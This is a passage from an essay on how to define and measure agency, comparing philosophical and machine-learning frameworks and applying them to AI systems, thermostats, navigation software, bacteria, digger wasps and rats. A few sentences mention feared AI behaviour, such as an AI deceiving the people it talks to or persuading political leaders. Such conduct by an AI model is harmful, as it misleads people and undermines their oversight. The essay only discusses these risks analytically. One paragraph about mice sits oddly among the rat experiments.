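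| Planning | – | Long-term planning | – | Planning | Intelligence (in part) | Making plans; plans that drive behaviour |
| Consequentialism | – | Goal-directedness (in part) | Adaptation | Goal-directedness (high end) | Goal-directedness | Caring about outcomes (a motivation) |
| Scale | – | Long-term planning (in part) | – | Planning (in part) | – | Time horizon (a motivation) |
| Coherence | – | – | Coherence | – | Goal-directedness (in part) | Carrying plans through |
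| Flexibility | Normativity (in part) | Underspecification (in part) | Adaptation | Autonomy (in part) | Intelligence (in part) | – |
| Not among the six | Individuality; asymmetry | Directness of impact | Degrees of freedom; influence; self-preservation | Efficacy; starting one's own activity | Affordances | Incentives |

### Does power count?

Ngo left out power to affect the world, but four of the other lists include it in some form. Dung included it and accepted the uncomfortable consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but can't otherwise move, have diminished agency. He held that they lack efficacy but score high on every other dimension. He did not think this was true of paraplegic people, who have many other ways of acting directly.

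MacDermott and colleagues went further and did not count a completely paralysed person who has no way to choose an action as an agent, though they noted that other uses of the word would include such a person. In their account, agency also depends on which events a diagram includes. If the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency in the diagram of his lawn, but he can still walk around the garden.

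Dung's dominance rule makes his result slightly less extreme. It implies that someone with locked-in syndrome has less agency than before the illness, but not less than a cat, because the person has far more intentionality than the cat.

Efficacy seems to describe a person's situation more than the person. Suppose someone with locked-in syndrome decides to sell a house, and a nurse reads their eye movements and passes the instruction to a lawyer. The patient surely sold the house, but the sale adds nothing to their efficacy because it depended on other people. If an engineer then connects an eye tracker to a computer, the patient can send the instruction directly. This raises their efficacy without changing how they make decisions. Similarly, connecting a language model to a bank account greatly increases what it can do without changing the model.

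People who want to predict harm do need to know about the bank account, but a measure that counts only direct effects would miss much of the harm. Dung conceded that an AI without efficacy might do enormous damage by deceiving the people it talks to, and Bengio and colleagues feared that one with superhuman powers of persuasion could influence political leaders. Carlsmith's approach seems better here. He treated an AI's options as separate from its agency, then asked what the two would lead to together.

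### The case for a single criterion

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that one test can separate agents from everything else. He began with Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts when it has learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings because an internal state tracks that feature. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets Dretske's condition, but so does AlexNet, an image classifier that hardly anyone would call an agent. During training, AlexNet guessed a label for each picture, received the correct one, and adjusted itself. It came to answer "panda" because some pattern inside it tracked pandas.

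Butlin found the difference in the effects of the outputs. AlexNet's guess doesn't affect which picture comes next. He contrasted it with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. After each move, DQN received only the change in its score and the next screen, and its move affected what that screen showed. To play well, it had to learn which moves make later points possible.

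DQN did this by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it could expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each move, it shifted the estimate in the direction of an error term:

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the action that looks best there, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

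For example, suppose a program starts in a room where it can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door for no points. Behind the door is a treasure worth 10. Its estimate of each move's value starts at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and for simplicity it corrects each error in full. The first time it takes the treasure, its estimate for that move rises to 10. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for the door rises to 9, while its estimate for the coin is at most 1. From then on it prefers the door, even though the door earns no points, because it leads to the treasure.

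Butlin counts a system as an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This criterion puts the boundary roughly where computer scientists already put it, and anyone who knows how a system was trained can usually apply it. It covers both programs like DQN, which pass credit for a reward back to earlier moves, and programs that use a model of their environment to look ahead.

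Having a function isn't enough to make something an agent. A heart can do its job well or badly, but only an agent learns to do one thing for the sake of another. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can even be said to act for reasons.

A language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent by this criterion, because nothing it wrote during training affected what it read next. Models that have since had reinforcement learning on long tasks probably are agents, because each step in those tasks affects the next.

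Dung replied that people use the concept of agency for too many purposes for one criterion to serve them all. DQN and a human both pass Butlin's test, so the test can't describe the differences between them. Some of these matter a great deal, such as whether a system can start acting unprompted or reflect on what it wants. Dung also denied that searching ahead amounts to acting for reasons in the usual philosophical sense. He classed it as goal-directed control, which his first dimension already covers.

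A newer proposal supports Dung's reply. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) also reduces agency to one essential property, the ability to model what one's actions would lead to. DQN stores how valuable its moves are without modelling their outcomes, so it seems to fail this test despite passing Butlin's. Both properties are worth recording in a profile. But Butlin only set out to say where agency begins, and Dung needs an answer to that question too.

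### Does behaviour have to be learned?

Butlin's learning requirement has some surprising results. A program that finds the best plan using a model its programmer supplied is not an agent, and neither is a network trained by supervised learning to copy every move DQN makes. But DQN itself remains an agent if engineers switch off its learning after training, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning history. Butlin also accepted that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

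Dennett had already asked Dretske why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could create the same link between an internal state and a response. One answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin called this answer "simple but unsatisfying". He suggested that agents may need some independence from the information that went into their design, but he mostly assumed that agency requires learning.

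Barandiaran and colleagues did not require learning, since a bacterium can satisfy their conditions with inherited behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues treated evolution as a slow kind of adaptation. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, and a species in a cold place may grow warmer fur over many generations. Dung held that a system can have minimal goal-directedness without learning anything, but that its planning counts only if it learned what leads to what. Chai and Railton made learning one of seven capacities, alongside representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, and autonomy. They noted that wired-in responses take few resources and work well in recurring situations, but make an agent less flexible when circumstances change.

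It helps to separate whether a system learned its behaviour from whether it can still learn. If DQN and its copy make the same moves and neither can learn any more, knowing their different histories does little to help an observer predict what they will do next, though it may help explain what the behaviour is for. A system that can still learn may discover a new way to score points after someone changes the game, so a profile should record this ability.

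### Self-awareness and intelligence

Of the lists in the table, only Ngo's includes self-awareness as a separate trait. Carlsmith required some self-awareness, because an AI that doesn't understand its situation won't notice that power is available or useful. Bengio and colleagues thought that situational awareness often arises when a system can observe its surroundings, keeps its goals over time, and is intelligent enough to put everything together. Chai and Railton included a system's own state among the things it may represent. Dung required reflection on one's reasons, but only for intentionality. He thought a system could in principle score high on all five dimensions without being conscious.

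Barandiaran and colleagues required an agent to be a self, but not to know anything about itself. The bacterium they describe produces its own boundary, but it can't detect where it is or how far it has swum. It detects only whether the concentration of a chemical rises or falls as it moves. So self-awareness doesn't seem necessary for agency in general, though it may be necessary for the kinds of agency that worry Ngo and Carlsmith.

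The lists disagree more about intelligence. Bengio and colleagues made it part of agency because a system that knows more and can think of more possibilities can make finer choices. MacDermott and colleagues included some competence by considering how effectively a system adapts. Dung wanted to keep agency distinct from intelligence, and pointed out that bacteria have some agency but apparently no intelligence. He still expected long-range planning to increase with general intelligence.

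Intelligence and agency are worth keeping separate. Ngo's bank forecaster could be brilliant with hardly any agency, and Bengio and colleagues hope to build something similar, so they too believe that intelligence can exist without the other traits. Whether intelligence tends to come with goals is one of the main open questions about AI. If the definition of agency includes intelligence, more intelligent systems will automatically score higher on agency, and the scores can't be used to answer that question.

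### Do goals come first?

Dung thought that goal-directedness is the most basic of his dimensions. He imagined a robot that moves entirely at random. He did not count it as an agent and gave it no score for autonomy or efficacy, even though it starts on its own and knocks things over without help, because it does none of this for a purpose. He held that the other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

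Barandiaran and colleagues put individuality first instead, since a norm has to belong to somebody. MacDermott and colleagues left open whether there is a set of independent dimensions from which all the others follow. The question is practical for Bengio and colleagues, because their safety plan works only if engineers can remove goals and leave intelligence in place. They acknowledged that the plan could fail if a user kept asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and connected it to software that carries out the answers. The combined system would then pursue the goal, even though the Scientist AI alone has none.

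Dung's argument about the random robot is convincing but hard to apply, because researchers disagree about which systems have goals. For example, Dung thought that a language model that has only learned to predict text passes his minimal test, because we can best predict what it does by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Bengio and colleagues denied that such a model is goal-directed, because matching patterns in human writing doesn't involve preferring one state of the world to another. Butlin also denied that it has goals, because it never learned to use its outputs to influence its later inputs. All three could agree on every fact about how the model works and still disagree about whether it has goals.

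## Are thermostats, calculators and navigation software agents?

It is hard to settle whether a language model has goals, partly because nobody fully understands how one works. We do fully understand how a thermostat works, so any disagreement about whether it has goals must be about what a goal is. Engineers and philosophers have argued about such devices since the 1940s.

### Purpose as feedback

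Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring what the object is made of. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but some other machines are not. A roulette wheel is designed to be random. A clock serves its designer's purpose,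 but its hands don't move toward any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random.

The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the target controls what it does next, and each correction reduces that distance. Feedback can also fail if the corrections are too large. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further each time until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

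They ranked feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes more prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" doesn't discuss thermostats, but its scheme gives an odd result for them, because the classification depends on where the observer draws the device's boundary. The paper classes an object that only controls outside energy as passive, and a passive object can't be purposeful. A wall thermostat controls energy that comes from the boiler, so on its own it is passive. If the boiler counts as part of the device, the behaviour is active, purposeful and guided by feedback, though not predictive.

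### A table and a pocket calculator

Dung saw no sense in ascribing goals to a table, which doesn't move. He also denied them to a pocket calculator, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. If someone means to type 17 × 24 but types 17 × 42, the calculator shows 714 and does nothing to correct the result to 408. Assuming that the calculator works as designed gives the same prediction of the display as assuming that it "wants" the right answer. Ngo likewise thought a calculator probably has none of his six traits.

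### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Unlike a calculator, a thermostat keeps returning something to the same state. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", went further and said that it has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) described a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off at a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gave it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no other beliefs, even about whether the heat is on, and it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to the language people use to describe it.

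McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and that he was partly trying to provoke, but he also had two serious reasons for ascribing beliefs to one. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, so "it believes the room is too cold" can be true of many devices that have little else in common. Talking about beliefs can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither did, and the cause was a stuck valve. For the same reason, he wanted to say that a thermostat still knows the room is cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace.

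In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's view his favourite exaggerated claim about computers and recited the three beliefs as a punchline. The passage is funny, but Searle doesn't explain there what a thermostat would need to have beliefs.

Dennett pointed out that even the belief "the room is too cold" is too much to attribute to a thermostat. Its mechanism specifies only that something is too low and that closing a switch should raise it. The same mechanism can regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it is attached to different inputs and outputs.

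Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a building. Eventually there is practically only one way to interpret its internal states, and at that stage Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. He thought there was no "magic moment" when it starts to have them.

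Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, largely agreed with Dennett but wanted a stricter rule. He held that explaining behaviour by beliefs and wants is legitimate only if it unites episodes that have nothing simpler in common. An animal may seek food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and only the idea of getting food connects them. But if a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule covers every case, and adding a desire explains nothing more. The same is true of a thermostat. Bennett accepted that the justification comes in degrees, but he thought some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

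### What a thermostat adapts to

People usually guess that a thermostat's goal is to keep the room at the temperature on the dial. One way to check is to change things around the thermostat and see what it does. The table assumes a thermostat of McCarthy's kind with its dial at 20°C, which closes the switch at 19°C to start the boiler and opens the switch at 21°C.

| Change | What the switch does | What happens to the room |
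|---|---|---|
| Someone opens a window for a while | Closes at 19°C | It cools, then recovers |
| Someone turns the dial to 17°C | Closes at 16°C and opens at 18°C | It settles at a lower temperature |
| Someone holds a flame under the sensor | Opens and stays open | It gets cold |
| Someone tapes an ice pack to the sensor | Closes and stays closed | It overheats |
| An engineer replaces the boiler with a cooler | Closes at 19°C and stays closed | It keeps getting colder |
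| The family goes on holiday | Carries on as usual | It stays warm with nobody in it |

The window and dial tests fit the guess, but the flame and ice pack tests do not, because the thermostat lets the room freeze or overheat when its sensor misreads the room's temperature. It would be more accurate to say that the thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor.

Even that description is hard to apply when the thermostat is connected to the cooler. When the room falls to 19°C, the thermostat closes the switch, and this now cools both the room and the sensor. At 15°C, opening the switch would at least stop the cooling, but the thermostat keeps it closed. Closing the switch used to warm the room, and the thermostat can't detect that it no longer does.

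In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat reacts to temperature, but its policy would stay the same if its heater were replaced with a cooler, so by itself it isn't an agent either. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and they suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

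Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs that learn by reinforcement. The training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't if it can no longer learn. Butlin reaches the opposite verdict on DQN because he asks how a system came to behave as it does, while Kenton and colleagues ask what it would do if things changed.

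MacDermott and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, instead rank systems by how agentic they are, with a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, which can choose only the heater's output. They also suggest defining a system's goal by the changes it adapts to, which would give an ordinary thermostat at most a very narrow goal. McCarthy wanted a controller that would know whether its actions had succeeded and adapt when they failed. Such a controller could detect that closing the switch had made the room colder and try opening it, so there would be a stronger case for saying that it cares about the room.

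### Navigators, recommenders and chess programs

Navigation software does adapt in this way, within its own domain. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes and a back road takes 35. The software recommends the motorway, but if a crash there adds 15 minutes, it switches to the back road. It compares courses of action by their expected outcomes, which is why Ngo called such software consequentialist to a limited extent. He thought it might also have some of the other traits he listed, but only slightly.

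Navigation software's agency has clear limits. A simple navigator may fail to model its own effects, sending thousands of drivers down the same back road without including them in its traffic forecast. MacDermott and colleagues describe navigators as somewhat goal-directed, but without any drive to preserve themselves. A navigator won't suggest stopping to buy a charger when its phone is about to die, even though it can't give directions once the phone is off.

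Navigation software scores low on Dung's criteria for other reasons. It lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for someone to enter a destination. It also lacks minimal efficacy because it only presents information for a person to act on. If the same software steers a car while a person supervises, it has some efficacy, and more if it can drive unsupervised.

A content recommender chooses which videos or posts to show someone next. MacDermott and colleagues group it with navigators, as somewhat goal-directed but with no drive to preserve itself. But recommenders vary too much for one placement to cover them all, and Butlin's contrast between an image classifier and DQN helps separate them. A recommender that learned only to predict clicks from old records is like the classifier. One that is also rewarded in training for what users watch the following week is more like DQN, because it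 can learn to show a video now for the sake of what that video leads people to watch later. Only the second has been trained to influence people, though the two might look the same to a user.

Dung counts a chess program as goal-directed because it is sometimes easier to understand its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen. A traditional program also does much of what Ngo meant by planning and consequentialism, since it examines many sequences of moves and picks one based on where it leads. But Dung's learning requirement seems to give the wrong result for a trait called planning. A program with entirely hand-written rules could look twenty moves ahead and still score nothing on his planning dimension, whereas a scrub jay that stores food for later gets some credit.

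A chess program does poorly by Dennett's standard of rich connections to the world. It would choose the same moves if its "queen" stood for something else that obeyed the same rules. It can plan much further ahead than a thermostat, but it has almost as little contact with the world.

### Does the verdict depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that such disagreements are unavoidable. They start from four conditions based largely on those of Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system does not determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

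The first choice is where the system ends. Under the 1943 scheme, the result changed depending on whether the thermostat included the boiler. The second choice is which causes to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies agents only relative to a choice of variables, and MacDermott and colleagues say the same of theirs.

The third choice is what counts as a real goal. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20°C can be described as wanting to output 20°C, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Shah raised the same problem about utility functions. The last choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always gives the same output for the same input, so one observer can call it adaptive and another fixed.

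Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. The argument shows that "is this an agent?" is an incomplete question without a frame of reference, but it doesn't follow that the choice of frame is arbitrary, as they also claim. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference too, but it is a matter of fact once the frame is fixed, and some frames are much more convenient than others for predicting a crash. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers might choose frames by how well they help predict or explain behaviour.

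Simple devices show how this could work. For the broken thermostat, "it wants 20°C" adds no predictions to "its output never changes". For a working thermostat, the goal of a warm room correctly predicts what happens after someone opens a window, but not what happens with the flame. The rule "close at 19°C, open at 21°C" predicts both and is just as short. For a navigator, the goal is the better description. If ten roads can each be open or closed, "it picks the fastest open route" covers every combination, while a list of responses would need up to 1,024 entries. A description of the program's algorithm would also include the goal, because the algorithm compares routes by travel time.

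This supports Dung's view that minimal goals are objective patterns in behaviour and do not exist only relative to an interpreter. Dennett held a similar view, but allowed that two interpretations of the same person might fit about equally well. He thought this hardly mattered in practice for anything as complex as a human. McCarthy compared the problem to breaking a code, where a very short message may have several solutions but a long one almost never does. A thermostat's behaviour is so simple that several interpretations may fit it, which may be why people have argued about it for so long.

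The comparison may make goals seem easier to identify than they are. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumption that researchers can list a system's possible goals and specify them precisely enough to test. One of its examples is the difference between wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. Most of a player's shots fit all of these goals. An observer could learn more by watching what the player does when comfortably ahead, since only someone who cares about the time has a reason to take risks to finish sooner. But however many matches the observer watches, there will always be other goals that fit everything seen so far.

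## How much agency do bacteria, insects and other animals have?

Unlike people, animals can't tell researchers what they want, so researchers have to change an animal's situation and watch what it does. For example, they move its prey, make its food sickening or shut it in a room without breakfast. Before these experiments, most people ranked animals by general impressions of cleverness. Philosophers and psychologists have since proposed more precise rankings.

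### Dennett's tower

Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, ranked creatures by how they find out which behaviour works. He described a tower with four floors:

- *Darwinian* creatures inherit fixed behaviour. Their genes vary, and natural selection removes the designs that behave badly.
- *Skinnerian* creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
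- *Popperian* creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in their heads first and discard the worst without performing them.
- *Gregorian* creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, above all words.

A Skinnerian creature can't learn from a mistake that kills it. A Popperian creature can avoid such a mistake, but only if its brain already holds a lot of information about how the world responds to actions. A Gregorian creature can get much of that information from others. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are probably Gregorian, because they learn from human writing and people can teach them new things in a prompt.

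Dennett warned that an animal's products may not reveal how it made them. A child could copy a weaverbird's nest blade by blade, following the same visible steps as the bird. But the bird apparently relies on inherited routines, each using the least information that will work. An experimenter can expose the difference by creating a situation that the routines don't fit. When one researcher played recordings of running water to beavers, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

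It is harder to say which animals are Popperian. In some discussions, Dennett included any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter which actions it tries, and this includes fish. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objected that this definition would include even a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings. He reserved the label for animals that can work out what would happen if they did something. He thought that people can do this and that some mammals and birds might be able to.

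### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed another ladder in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), based on how animals control their behaviour. Its publisher, Penguin, lists the steps in evolutionary order as goal-directed agency in ancient vertebrates, intentional agency in ancient mammals, rational agency in ancient great apes, and socially normative agency in ancient humans.

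*Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, Econlib's review of the book, describes what each step added. Early vertebrates could set goals instead of only reacting to stimuli. Early mammals could also switch strategies for reaching a goal. Apes could predict what other animals would do based on their own tendencies, and humans could adopt a goal together.

Tomasello uses lizards, squirrels and great apes as living examples of the first three steps. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* illustrates the last step with his comparison of chimpanzees and children. When chimpanzees hunt a monkey together, each grabs what it can afterwards, and those that didn't help may eat just as well as those that did. Three-year-old children facing a task for two will agree to work together. In a later book, *Agency and Cognitive Development*, Tomasello argues that children go through a similar sequence. Infants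 represent what is actually the case, toddlers from about nine months also represent what is possible, and children of three or four also represent what must or ought to be so.

Both ladders put humans at the top because of what people do together, but learning from others did not appear late in evolution. Godfrey-Smith cites reports of imitation in red-footed tortoises and stingrays, which have no notable social lives, and a more disputed report in octopuses. He therefore thought that the tower turns into a network above the Skinnerian floor, with several routes that animals can take in any order. Bees, for example, can learn to choose the larger of two shapes and apply the rule to a new pair, and they can find their way home as if they had a map, but they may not really understand cause and effect.

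### How a bacterium finds food

Tomasello's ladder begins with vertebrates, but the simplest serious candidate for an agent is a single cell. *E. coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims with several rotating filaments. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward for about a second. When some of the motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, ending up pointing in a new, largely random direction. The cell can't steer toward food, but it can keep swimming the same way for longer by delaying the next tumble.

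Receptors on the cell's surface bind chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate. When more of the chemical binds, the cell makes less of the activated form of CheY, a protein that makes the motors turn clockwise. So the cell tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Over the next few seconds, enzymes attach chemical tags to the receptors until their activity returns to normal. These tags act as a short memory that lets the cell compare the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago.

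A bacterium can climb a food gradient just by making longer runs toward the food than away from it. Suppose a cell moves back and forth along a line at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds toward the food and 1 second away from it. One run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it gains 10 micrometres every 2.5 seconds, ignoring the time it spends tumbling.

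MacDermott and colleagues include bacteria among agents, and Dung counts them as minimally goal-directed. If a current sweeps a cell away from food, the cell will start moving toward higher concentrations of food again from wherever it ends up. However, a single rule, to tumble less when the measured concentration rises, explains the behavior in all of these cases, so by Bennett's standard we don't need to attribute a desire to the cell.

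Experiments with chemicals that *E. coli* can't use also count against a richer interpretation of its behavior. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that the bacterium swims toward some substances it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swim toward it. The cell responds to what its receptors detect, whether or not the chemical benefits it, much as a thermostat regulates the temperature of its sensor. However, *E. coli* has another receptor that responds to changes in its own energy production, so its swimming depends partly on how well the cell is doing.

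### Learning what goes with what

A single *E. coli* cell forgets within seconds, but many animals can change their behaviour for much longer. Godfrey-Smith argued that Dennett had left out a level between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, made up of animals that learn which events go together. He called these animals Humean, after the philosopher David Hume. This ability is very widespread. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has it with only 302 neurons, and one old study reported it in a sea anemone, which has no brain.

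Learning from reward seems to be less common than learning associations. A 2013 survey that Godfrey-Smith relied on lists it in bees, crabs and crickets but in no worms. Every group on the list that learns from reward also learns associations. He treated the gaps in the list cautiously, because an experimenter may have used the wrong stimulus and journals are less likely to publish failures.

Some specialists doubt that learning from reward is separate from learning by association. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as it could learn that a bell predicts food. Godfrey-Smith replied that this would lead the rat to expect food whenever it happened to press, but would give it no reason to press again. So an animal could be very good at predicting events and still be unable to learn how to cause them. This makes learning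 from reward a better sign of agency than learning by association, even though both improve an animal's chances of survival.

### The digger wasp

The best-known evidence that insects lack flexibility is the story behind the word "sphexish". A female *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside before pulling it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the popular version, one experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and she did this every time.

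Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the popular version of the wasp story to a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "sphexish", then spread it through cognitive science. Wooldridge had apparently taken it from a 1931 biology book, but he left out its description, in the same paragraph, of a wasp that stopped repeating herself.

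The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who ran the original experiment, also had mixed results. He moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and others in her colony were just as persistent. But wasps from another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Fabre believed that God had fixed each species' instincts, and he regarded these wasps as exceptions.

Later experimenters also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American *Sphex* on three days, and she changed her routine after four displacements on the first two days and after seven on the third. In the 1940s Gerard Baerends found that wasps of a related species repeated the visit up to twenty times before giving it up. Walter Teschner got only three or four repeats from another related species, and noticed that some of these wasps go into the burrow to turn round. A wasp that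 does this has to learn a new way of turning before she can skip the visit.

In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test. She put the prey in 15 different places around the burrow, in random order, for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five stopped looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. So of the 22 wasps that completed the series or broke out, almost half broke out. Brockmann thought that repeating the visit was useful, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way.

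Keijzer concluded that we can learn little about insects in general from the story, and the evidence supports him. The cricket test covers a few seconds of a wasp's life. Baerends and his wife found that the wasps they studied look after several nests at once, inspect each one, and bring more or fewer caterpillars depending on the state of the larva, sometimes a day later. Chittka and Rossi, in *Social cognition in insects*, describe wasps that recognise one another's faces and bumblebees that learn simple tool use by watching other bees.

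None of this establishes that a wasp represents her goal. A wasp that stops going inside after five failures may be comparing outcomes, or her tendency to go inside may weaken each time. The cricket test can't distinguish these explanations, because the wasp experiences the result of her behaviour on every trial.

### Rats and sickening food

Experiments on rats avoid this problem by changing the value of the outcome while the animal is doing something else. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reports two such experiments. Hungry rats pressed a lever to get one type of food and received another type without having to press. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session.

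Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got another free; the foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets. After training, Adams and Dickinson took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused to eat it. For the experimental group this was the earned food, and for the control group it was the free food. Adams and Dickinson then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group.

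Each part of the design excludes a different explanation:

- The control group had been ill too, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests with food confirmed that the two groups had comparably strong aversions.
- The rats had never pressed the lever and then received a food they disliked, so they couldn't have learned from experience that pressing now had a bad result.
- Pressing produced no food during the test, so they couldn't learn it then either.

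The remaining explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now repulsive. A rat driven only by a stored tendency to press would have had no reason to slow down, because nothing had weakened that tendency. Psychologists therefore take the drop in pressing as evidence of goal-directed control.

Manusky and colleagues let their mice fill up on the reward before the test. Another concern with this method is that an animal may consume more on one test day than on another. They measured how much each mouse drank before the test and found no difference between the conditions or groups.

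The test can show that a rat represents the food its pressing leads to, a few seconds ahead, but not that it can plan a sequence of steps or think about tomorrow. A negative result is ambiguous unless the experimenter checks that the animal dislikes the food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) describes a 1980 study in which Adams trained rats for five days and then made the food sickening. The rats kept pressing as much as the controls when no food came, but pressed less once the lever produced the food again, which showed that they disliked it and had been pressing anyway.

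### What turns an action into a habit?

Habits are usually explained by practice. In a 1982 study by Adams, devaluing the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 rewards but not in rats that had earned 500. However, the rats in his 1980 study had formed a habit after only five days, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

Perez and Dickinson point to how the lever pays out. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time on average, and the next press collects it. If $B$ is the number of presses per minute and $Y$ the number of rewards per minute, the two schedules give roughly

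$$Y_{\text{ratio}} = nB, \qquad Y_{\text{interval}} = \frac{B}{tB + a}$$

where $n$ is the chance that a press pays off, $t$ is the average wait in minutes, and $a$ is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose that $n$ is 0.1, $t$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1. A rat that doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 per minute doubles its rewards on the ratio schedule, from 1 to 2 per minute. On the interval schedule its rewards rise only from about 1.7 to 1.8.

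On this theory, rats stay goal-directed as long as they notice that pressing more brings more food. In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules first for the chance that a press would bring food, and then for the rate of reward. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. The theory also fits *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, which reports that rats working for alcohol on a ratio schedule still pressed less once they had drunk their fill, even after at least 100 training sessions.

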